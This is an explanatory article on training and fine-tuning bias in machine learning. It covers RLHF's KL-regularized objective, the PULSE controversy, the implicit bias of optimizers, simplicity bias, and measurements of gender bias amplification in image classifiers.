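# Training bias in deep learning and fine-tuning bias in reinforcement learning

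## What training bias is and how it is told apart from data bias

A machine-learning system can favour some outcomes over others for reasons that its training examples do not explain. The cause may be the training method, such as the formula used to score errors or the point at which training stopped. Neither "training bias" nor "fine-tuning bias" has one agreed definition. Here, training bias means a systematic tilt in a trained model that comes from the training procedure and changes when developers change that procedure but keep the data the same. Fine-tuning bias is training bias that enters when developers train an already trained model further, mostly by reinforcement learning. Data bias is a skew already present in the examples, labels or human judgements a system learns from.

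### How a model learns from examples and from rewards

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised training, developers supply examples that pair an input with the output they want, such as a photograph with the label "cat". The network computes an output for each input, and a loss function turns the gap between that output and the desired one into a single number, the loss. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of these steps, the loss on the examples is low. The final weights depend on the examples and also on the choice of loss function, step size, starting weights and stopping point.

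Reinforcement learning does not use reference answers. A policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each possible action. The system tries an action and receives a numerical reward. The update then raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers that of actions that did worse. Because the policy produces the attempts it learns from, changing the training procedure also changes those attempts. Holding "the data" fixed therefore means holding fixed the tasks, the environment and the judgements behind the reward.

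A language model goes through both kinds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score responses. The language model, now acting as a policy, is then trained to score well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is right, which suits mathematics and code. Developers combine these stages in different ways. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows one open family of models, OLMo 2, through pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning,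 direct preference optimization (which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model) and RLVR. Each stage starts from the previous stage's final weights.

### What optimizing a reward does to a policy

RLHF needs a route from "people preferred this answer to that one" to a numerical score. The usual route is a model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

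$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change any prediction. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes. They adjust the scores to maximize the average of $\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the response a person chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected.

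The policy then trains to earn a high reward, but pays a charge for moving away from the reference model, the model from which this round of fine-tuning began:

$$J(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]}_{\text{average reward}} - \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The best policy is the one with the highest $J(\pi)$. Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same quantity for the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the policy's responses to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence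 is penalized, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the best possible policy in a few lines. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log\exp(r/\beta)$ then merges the reward and the penalty into the average of a single logarithm, that of $\pi$ divided by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. The denominator need not add up to one over all responses, so the next step divides it by its own sum, $Z(x)$. This leaves over a term, $-\log Z(x)$, on which the policy has no influence. The rest is a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimum is therefore

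$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Two responses with equal rewards keep the same odds they had in the reference model, while unequal rewards multiply the odds. If two answers start with equal odds and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ favours that answer by $e^2$, about 7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.05$ it favours it by $e^4$, about 55 to 1. The comparisons, the reward model and the starting point are the same in both cases, so the stronger preference comes only from the developer's change to $\beta$, which makes it a simple case of fine-tuning bias. The formula assumes a policy that can take any probabilities; *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states it for a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each response to each prompt. A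 real network shares its weights across all prompts and only approaches the optimum, and the remaining error may also favour some responses over others.

### Four meanings of "bias"

*Five views on the foundations of data science* calls "bias" perhaps "the most useless word in data science", and the complaint is partly fair, because the word has different meanings in different fields. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is its systematic error, which is the average estimate over many samples minus the true value. In learning theory, bias means a learner's preference for some solutions over others that fit the examples equally well. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning needs such a preference, because the examples alone do not determine what to predict for other cases. When the preference comes from the training algorithm, it is usually called implicit bias.

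Public debate about bias mostly concerns unequal results for social groups. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as unequal performance or outcomes along lines such as race and gender. She lists the data, the loss function and the tuning of training settings among its sources, and counts the slogan "bias in, bias out" among the field's myths. "Bias" can also mean a skew in a model's behaviour that need not involve any social group, such as a tendency to give long answers or agree with the user.

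One of these properties can be present without the others. For example, a data set can represent a population accurately, and so be unbiased in the statistical sense, while still encoding that population's prejudices. *Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) takes this point from earlier work on AI ethics. "Training bias" can involve any of the four meanings, because the term refers to where a bias came from rather than what it consists of.

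### The dispute over PULSE

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a pixelated picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that produces sharp faces from blurred ones, and got back a picture of a white man. The program (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020, *PULSE*) uses a separate network, StyleGAN, that can generate realistic faces. It searches those faces for one that shrinks to the same pixels as the input, rather than sharpening the input itself. Many different faces meet that condition, so the result depends on which faces StyleGAN generates readily and on how the search moves among them.

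In an exchange collected by The Gradient, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that StyleGAN had been trained on mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on a data set from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." LeCun replied that he had never meant *only* the data, and named the features, the architecture, the objective function and the deployment as other causes, but he still blamed the data in the case of PULSE. Bias could enter older systems through features that engineers designed by hand, whereas deep networks learn their features from raw input, which in his view leaves the data as the main source. El Mahdi El Mhamdi objected in a tweet, without experimental evidence, that the choice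 of loss matters even with the entire American population as training data. He wrote that minimizing squared error favors an average and would make almost everyone look white, while minimizing absolute error favors a median and might let more people look Black.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. When other researchers brought up the preferences built into every learning algorithm, LeCun said that he had not meant bias in that sense. Gebru's objection went beyond algorithms. In a tutorial that VentureBeat quotes, she said that fairness concerns society as well as data sets and mathematics. In *Power, Harms, and Data*, Loukides (2020) grants that the training data were at fault and asks why they lacked the pictures. Experiments on a network can't answer that question, but they can answer the narrower one of whether PULSE's data alone produced its white faces.

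### Two tests

One test for training bias holds the data fixed and changes the training procedure. If the skew changes by more than chance would produce, the procedure contributes to it. The other test balances the data with respect to the skew and runs the same procedure again. Any remaining skew has a source other than the imbalance the experimenter removed.

Menon and colleagues tried a version of the fixed-data test after the criticism. They altered the region that PULSE searches and restarted the search from many random points, but neither change had an effect. They concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white. But according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN and the same Obama picture just by starting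 the search elsewhere. A handful of images is too few to show whether the bias came from StyleGAN or from the search.

In a cleaner experiment, reported in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats. They then used it to reconstruct blurred pictures with two methods, PULSE and posterior sampling, which draws a picture at random according to how probable each one is given the blurred input. From images of 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs and only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. Posterior sampling turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats. Cats made up 20% of the test pictures but, by these counts, about 5% of PULSE's output and 18% of posterior sampling's. Both methods used the same generator, trained on the same data, so the difference comes from the reconstruction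 method.

A calculation by Jalal and colleagues explains how this can happen. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given blurred picture. Even the most cat-like picture then shows a dog with probability at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A method that always returns the most probable animal will return a dog every time, whereas one that samples from the probabilities will return a cat up to a third of the time. This fault is not strictly training bias, because the search runs only when somebody uses the finished generator, but the logic of the test is the same.

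*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer et al., 2024) used the neutral-data test to check LeCun's prediction directly. It trained five methods on about 87,000 photographs spread nearly evenly over seven racial categories, and again on a subset of about 20,000 in which more than 80% of the faces were white. It then gave the methods images too blurred to contain any information about race. PULSE produced almost only white faces after training on the skewed set. After training on the balanced set, it produced no white faces, and almost every face was classified as Southeast Asian or Latino. LeCun was right that other data would remove the tilt towards white faces, but balanced data did not give balanced output. With the same change in training data, the distance from an even racial mix fell from 5.20 to 0.08 for DDRM, a diffusion-based method, but only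 from 5.67 to 2.43 for PULSE. The comparison is limited because the two training sets differ in size as well as racial mix, and the classifier that assigned race to the outputs is only about 71% accurate.

These experiments show that a procedure can either amplify a skew or create one. It *amplifies* a skew when the model's output is skewed in the same direction as the data but more strongly, as happened when PULSE was tested with cats. With a generator trained on 80% cats, the errors reversed and 123 of 125 dogs became cats, so the data determined the direction of the skew while the search determined its size. Image classifiers can exaggerate the link between a group and a label in much the same way. A procedure *creates* a skew when the data show none, which is the more likely explanation for PULSE's result on the balanced faces. Amplification requires both the data and the procedure, so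 it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the skew to each.

Both tests can mislead. The first depends on what counts as "neutral" data, which has no single meaning. A data set that matched the population of the United Kingdom would be mostly white, as The Verge points out, and one with equal numbers of each race may still differ by race in lighting or pose, which could cause any skew that survives. The fixed-data test can mislead because results also vary by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. On a benchmark that pairs stereotyped sentences with altered ones, the overall scores lay within 3.94 percentage points of each other, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spread over 19.44 points. That variation arose by chance and favours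 no particular direction, so it is noise rather than systematic bias. Comparing a single run of each procedure therefore gives only weak evidence.

### How much the data explain

*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) is the best-known argument against attributing bias to data alone. Hooker argues that rebalancing a data set is often impractical because developers must know in advance which attribute will cause trouble, and have labels for it and for every feature that can stand in for it. They seldom have either for large collections of images or text. She also argues that developers express a preference about the final model when they choose its architecture, loss, optimizer and settings. Researchers readily accept this about test accuracy. Fairness also changes when developers tune for something else, even though a standard loss contains no term for it. For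 instance, pruning a network or adding noise for privacy can reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones. The length of training matters too, because networks learn rare and difficult features late, so these are the first they miss when training stops early. Hooker attributes the harm to data and design together, and considers design often the easier of the two to change.

Her examples, however, mostly begin with a group that the data underrepresent. A defender of the data-first view can argue that nothing in a loss function or an optimizer refers to race or sex, so if a model disfavours a group, something in the examples must have distinguished that group. Correcting the examples then removes the cause, while changing the loss only dampens the effect. Language models provide strong evidence for this view. Yahia and colleagues measured social stereotypes at more than 780 points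 in the training of several models. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotypes appeared within the first 7% of pretraining, and its strongest stereotypes were those whose words occur together most often in its corpus. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, barely changed the overall score. They conclude that debiasing has to happen during pretraining. In medical imaging, Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021), in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, cite their earlier finding that data sets with too few images of one sex produce biased diagnostic classifiers. They add, citing Hooker, that data are "definitely not the only factor".

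For social stereotypes in language models, the data-first view is largely right. It is less useful when the bias doesn't depend on how often a group appears in the data. If an agent overestimates the value of its actions, for example, there is no underrepresented category to add data for. Changing the data also doesn't always have the effect that advocates of this view expect. Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models with different pretraining mixtures and found broadly similar stereotypes in all of them. Training on a mixture of two corpora gave a score of 63.49% on one benchmark, higher than training on either corpus alone (60.97% and 61.92%).

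Fine-tuning makes the sources of bias harder to separate, because the base model already reflects the data it was pretrained on. Arriagada-Bruneau reports a study by Degelin and colleagues of systems that recommend research grants, built on the pretrained language model BERT. The systems remained biased against Black applicants after the researchers had balanced the fine-tuning data and removed explicit marks of identity. The neutral-data test alone cannot show that fine-tuning caused this bias, because BERT had already learned from a large body of text that nobody had balanced, and the bias may have come from there. The optimal policy likewise depends on the reference model, since $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ multiplies every term in its formula. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) addresses this problem in a study of cognitive biases like those psychologists find in people. It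 repeats the same fine-tuning with different random seeds to measure the effect of chance, then compares OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which differ in both their pretraining and their instruction data and whose biases moved in opposite directions under fine-tuning. Without such a design, the safest comparison is between two fine-tuning procedures that start from the same base model and use the same data. Any bias the base model already had is then common to both, so a consistent difference between the results comes from the procedure.

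## Gradient descent and the choice among solutions that fit equally well

Two training procedures can produce different models from the same data, even when the data consist of a single example. Suppose a linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from an input $(x_1, x_2)$, and the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit this example perfectly. Infinitely many pairs do this, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3), and the data provide no basis for choosing among them. The training algorithm therefore determines which pair the model learns, which is implicit bias in its simplest form.

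### One example, several answers

Take the squared error $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$ as the loss. Its gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each weight, is

$$2\,(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2).$$

The gradient is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent moves the second weight twice as far as the first at every step. Suppose both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.05. The model predicts 0, the gradient is (−10, −20), and the first step changes the weights to (0.5, 1). The prediction is now 2.5, and the next step changes the weights to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 2).

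Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves every weight by the same amount. Both slopes stay negative while the prediction is below 5. With a step size of 1/3, the weights go from (0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3) after one step and (5/3, 5/3) after five. These weights also predict exactly 5, but the two models give different predictions for other inputs. Gradient descent from a different starting point gives a third pair of weights.

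| Procedure | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the general rule for linear models with many examples. Gradient descent reaches the perfect fit closest to the starting weights in ordinary distance. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that those inputs span, and only one perfect fit can be reached that way. The result holds for any step size at which training converges. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a random subset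 of the examples.

Sign descent corresponds to another way of measuring distance. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) describes it as steepest descent when a step's length is measured by its largest coordinate. The weights (5/3, 5/3) are consistent with this, since no other perfect fit has a smaller largest weight. But methods of this kind do not always find the closest solution by their own measure of distance. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample with three weights that holds even with infinitely small steps.

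The example has some bearing on practice because of Adam, a very widely used optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent slopes. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that Adam's first step is exactly a sign-descent step. In the one-example problem, the second slope is always twice the first, and the division cancels that factor of two. Adam therefore moves both weights equally and also heads for (5/3, 5/3), ignoring the tiny constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero.

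### The maximum-margin result

Classification needs a different analysis. Suppose that each label $y$ is +1 or −1, that a linear model predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, and that the data are linearly separable, meaning some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The usual loss for one example is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. Multiplying correct weights by ten changes none of the classifications but lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing and never reach a minimum. Only their direction can converge, and it fully determines the boundary between the classes.

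Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where it settles. After $t$ steps the weights are $\hat{w}\log t$ plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all, where

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } n.$$

This $\hat{w}$ defines the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The loss has no margin term. The effect comes from the exponential in the loss, which makes an example's pull on the weights shrink roughly as $e^{-s}$, where $s = y\,w\cdot x$ is its score. An example with a score of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a score of 10. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary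 have any influence, and they push it away from themselves. Unlike under squared error, the starting weights don't affect the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the maximum margin picks out one classifier among many perfect ones, as the smallest distance picks out one solution in regression.

Gradient descent approaches this boundary extremely slowly. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but for almost all data sets the distance to the final direction falls only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on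 the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have produced a noticeably worse classifier.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews how much of this holds for deep networks. Fully connected networks without nonlinearities still converge to the maximum-margin separator. If each layer can only rescale its inputs one by one, the same training favours classifiers that use few inputs, even though both architectures compute only linear functions. The results for nonlinear networks are weaker. They cover "homogeneous" networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. If training reaches a low enough loss in these networks, it converges to a point that meets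 the necessary conditions for a maximum margin, measured in the space of weights. That point need not be a global maximum, or even a local one.

Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, are not homogeneous, and in 2022 Vardi described their implicit bias as not well understood. Losses without an exponential tail have other biases. The theorems also describe training that continues forever. In one family of networks that Vardi discusses, if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as small as $10^{-10}$, the scale of the starting weights determines which kind of solution it reaches. Theory therefore gives good reason to expect that training favors some solutions over others in the networks people use, but it seldom identifies which ones.

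### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested for such a preference directly in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built data sets in which several features predict the label equally well and differ only in the complexity of the rule each requires, measured by the number of straight pieces in the simplest boundary that gets the best possible accuracy. In one data set, each input had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to classify every example. One coordinate was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated them. Each of the other 49 arranged the classes in five alternating bands and required four cuts.

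To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers replaced the values of some coordinates with values from randomly chosen examples, so that those coordinates no longer carried any information about the label. Scrambling the simple coordinate in this way reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the others had no effect. The result held for three types of network, and again with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing from the data. In a version with images, each picture joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

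This preference can lower accuracy even on new examples of the same kind. Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate noisy, so that it predicted only 95% of labels while each complex coordinate still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the noisy coordinate and got about 95% of test examples right, although using any complex coordinate would have given 100%. Tuning the step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay (which shrinks the weights towards zero) did not help. Deleting the noisy coordinate solves the problem, but the complex coordinates already predicted the labels better, so the reliance on the noisy one must come from the network and its training.

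*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) shows the same preference when the training data contain a correlation. In its Colored MNIST data, 99% of the handwritten digits appear in a colour that goes with that digit. The networks were tested on images in which every digit appears equally often in every colour. A network trained to name the digit was right 50.34% of the time, against 96.41% for one trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour was right 99.97% of the time, although the digit was now the misleading clue and the correlation was just as strong. In photographs where the type of object was correlated with a type of image corruption, such as blur or noise, accuracy at naming the object fell from 80.00% to 22.72%, while accuracy at naming the corruption hardly changed.

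A correlation in the data misleads a network only if the unintended attribute is easier to learn than the intended one. Nam and colleagues found signs of this during training. The loss on images that fit the correlation quickly dropped to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions first rose and began to fall only afterwards. Other image classifiers that exaggerate a link between a group and a label may rely on the same kind of shortcut.

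Their repair uses this order of learning by training two networks side by side. The first network's loss emphasizes the examples it already fits well, which pushes it towards the shortcut. The second gives extra weight to the examples that the first gets wrong. With the training data unchanged, accuracy at naming digits rose from 50.34% to 74.01%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Accuracy on the corrupted photographs rose from 22.72% to 41.37%, recovering about a third. The method needs no labels for colour or corruption, but it assumes that the easy attribute is the unwanted one.

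That assumption is often false, which is the main argument for simplicity bias. A network with far more weights than examples could fit its training set in countless ways, most of which would fail on new data. Vardi notes that gradient training still tends to find solutions that work on new data, even without an explicit penalty on complexity. He reports the explanation that the algorithm implicitly keeps some measure of complexity low. For linear classifiers there is a proof, which relies on the fact that a large margin on the training data guarantees a low error on new data of the same kind.

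For deep networks the argument is incomplete. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that classical learning theory proves a connection between accuracy on new data and the simplicity of a whole *class* of models. Recent explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, without a comparable proof. The survey also reports an argument that networks built from ReLUs, the most common nonlinear units, have a bias that suits images well and tabular data poorly. Simplicity bias seems to be an assumption about the task more than a general advantage. It helps when the simplest pattern in the training data also holds in use, and hurts when it doesn't, as when a digit's colour predicts its label only in the training data.

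### What changes when the optimizer changes

If gradient descent's preference among solutions helps on some tasks and hurts on others, developers could choose an optimizer for the kind of solution it finds, as *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) recommends. This only makes sense if the choice of optimizer affects what a network learns as well as how fast.

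Vasudeva and colleagues found such a difference between SGD and Adam. They put a red patch in the corner of every handwritten 0 and a green patch on every 1 and 2, trained a small network to tell the two groups apart, and swapped the colours for the test. The SGD network got 66.6% of the test images right, and the Adam network 86%. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of its predictions, against 84% for Adam, which suggests that it had learned a simpler rule. Adam had a modest advantage on pictures that combined digits and vehicles, much like those of Shah and colleagues. The digit matched the label 95% of the time, and the vehicle always did. Both networks mostly followed the digit, and accuracy on the worst combination of digit and vehicle was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam.

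*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that whether SGD is more prone to shortcuts than another optimizer depends on the shortcut. Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts every update so that it is equally strong in all the directions it contains. In simple linear networks, plain gradient descent learns patterns one after another, and the time it needs for a pattern of strength $s$ is proportional to $1/s$. A simplified form of Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes weak ones first because they have less far to go. The time it needs is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak pattern as the strong one, while simplified Muon takes half as long.

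The researchers then added one bright pixel to every handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the label. They tested the networks on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The SGD network more often followed the handwriting and the Muon network more often followed the pixel, although both had trained on identical images. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the Muon network followed the handwriting more often than the SGD network did. An optimizer that learns the strongest pattern first is safer when that pattern is the intended one, which probably explains why Vasudeva and colleagues, who used a conspicuous patch, found the opposite ranking.

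Dragutinović and colleagues also report that a small transformer trained with SGD learned to count in steps that were missing from its training data, while the same model trained with Muon did not. But SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to the cross-entropy loss that language models use, and also when they added layer normalization or feed-forward layers, which are standard parts of a transformer. Each experiment ran for a few minutes on a single graphics card, so the results provide little evidence about Muon in large language models.

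In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) compared SGD, Adam and Muon on real data. They used each optimizer to train four types of network to forecast how much the prices of large American shares would fluctuate the next day. For better control of chance, they gave all three optimizers the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order. They measured how far apart the forecasts were on 564,795 held-out observations. In eleven of twelve comparisons, changing the optimizer moved the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as retraining with the same optimizer and a new random seed. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer, where the two distances were about equal.

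These models' typical errors differed by less than 0.7%, but their forecasts differed from one another by 5% to 17% of a typical error. The update rule may not explain the whole difference, because Cortesi and colleagues tuned the step size and weight decay separately for each combination of network and optimizer. The results still show that the training procedure as a whole changed the model in ways that the data don't explain and that comparing accuracy would not reveal. When the researchers used the forecasts to rank shares and build portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between models, at similar risk-adjusted returns before costs.

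## Image classifiers that exaggerate a correlation in their data

In imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with activities and the people doing them, 33% of the cooks in the training pictures are men. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on these pictures to name the activity and the person in each. On new photographs from the same collection, the model named a man as the cook only 16% of the time. This is called bias amplification, which means that a model's predictions link group and label more strongly than its training data do.

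Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of the more common sex rose between the training labels and the predictions. The average rise was 5.0 percentage points over 212 activities in imSitu, and 3.6 points over 66 kinds of object in another collection, MS-COCO. Stronger skews grew more, with a rise of 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up over 70% of the training examples.

The correction adjusts the trained model's scores, without retraining it, until the predicted sex ratio for each activity across the test set is close to the ratio in the training data. This reduced amplification on the test images by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The share of men among the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%.

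### Faults in the first measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reexamined the object predictions and found a much simpler repair. The model had answered "man" for 75.6% of the test pictures, but only 71.2% showed men. They adjusted the score threshold for answering "man" until the two shares matched, which reduced average amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. The repair by Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 0.021. Most of the measured effect on objects therefore came from a badly placed threshold, which can be moved without retraining. However, an average near zero can hide errors that cancel between objects.

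The measure also had faults. It classed ovens as correlated with men because men appear in 56% of the MS-COCO pictures that contain an oven. But the collection has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so 56% is below the share expected by chance, and ovens are actually correlated with women. The model exaggerated that correlation by lowering the share of men by 10 percentage points, yet the measure recorded a decrease in bias.

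With keyboards, the fault was instead in how the model recognized sex. Men made up 70% of the people in pictures labelled with a keyboard and 83% in the model's predictions. The model predicted men too often in pictures of keyboards but predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, so improving the object detector would not have fixed the problem. Wang and Russakovsky therefore proposed a measure with two separate values, one for a group's influence on the predicted label and one for the label's influence on the predicted group.

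### Inverted images as artificial groups

Neither study could control how hard it is to recognize a person's sex or an activity. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built a task in which they could control the groups. They used CIFAR-10, its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They randomly labelled half the classes "positive" and the rest "negative", and trained ResNets to tell the two apart. They also inverted some pictures, as in a photographic negative, and treated inverted and ordinary pictures as two groups. Most results are averages over 20 random assignments of the classes.

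A number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/2 sets the bias. A positive picture is inverted with probability $1/2-\epsilon$ and a negative one with probability $1/2+\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ inversion carries no information about the label, and at $\epsilon = 1/2$ it determines the label. Inversion is easy to detect. A network trained to do so was right on all the Fashion MNIST pictures and 96% of the CIFAR-100 ones.

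Hall and colleagues used the part of the directional measure that concerns a group's influence on the predicted label:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,\,t} s_{at}\,\big[P(\hat{t}\mid a) - P(t\mid a)\big].$$

Here $P(t\mid a)$ is the true share of group $a$ with label $t$, and $P(\hat{t}\mid a)$ is the share that the model labels $t$. The sign $s_{at}$ is +1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance, and −1 otherwise. The sum runs over all pairs of group and label, and the fraction in front turns it into an average.

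If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and half the pictures are positive, then 30% of the inverted pictures and 70% of the ordinary ones are positive. A model might instead label 25% of the inverted pictures and 75% of the ordinary ones positive. Inverted pictures are correlated with the negative label, so five points too few positives and five points too many negatives each count as +0.05. The ordinary pictures add the same two amounts with the labels exchanged. All four terms are +0.05, so the amplification is 0.05.

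A model that classified pictures only by whether they were inverted would score 0.3. A perfect classifier would score 0, but it would still call ordinary pictures positive more than twice as often as inverted ones, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the predictions are free of bias.

### What changed the amplification

At intermediate values of $\epsilon$, the networks consistently amplified the bias. The effect generally grew with $\epsilon$ until the skew was nearly total, which left little to exaggerate. Hall and colleagues then ran the fixed-data test for training bias, keeping the pictures the same and changing the network. They varied the number of layers from 8 to 110, the number of channels in the first layer from 4 to 64, and the weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01. Each time, amplification followed a V shape, lowest at medium capacity.

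They suggest different causes for the two arms of the V. A small network has room only for features that are easy to extract, and inversion is the easiest. A large network can learn both the object and the inversion, and can use the inversion to become more confident about the object. The experiments don't test these explanations directly, but they show that the settings that maximize accuracy don't minimize amplification. A weight decay of 0.00019 gave the highest accuracy, while 0.00052 gave the least amplification. Accuracy also kept rising with depth and width past the point where amplification was lowest. A developer who tunes for accuracy alone will therefore tend to get more amplification than necessary.

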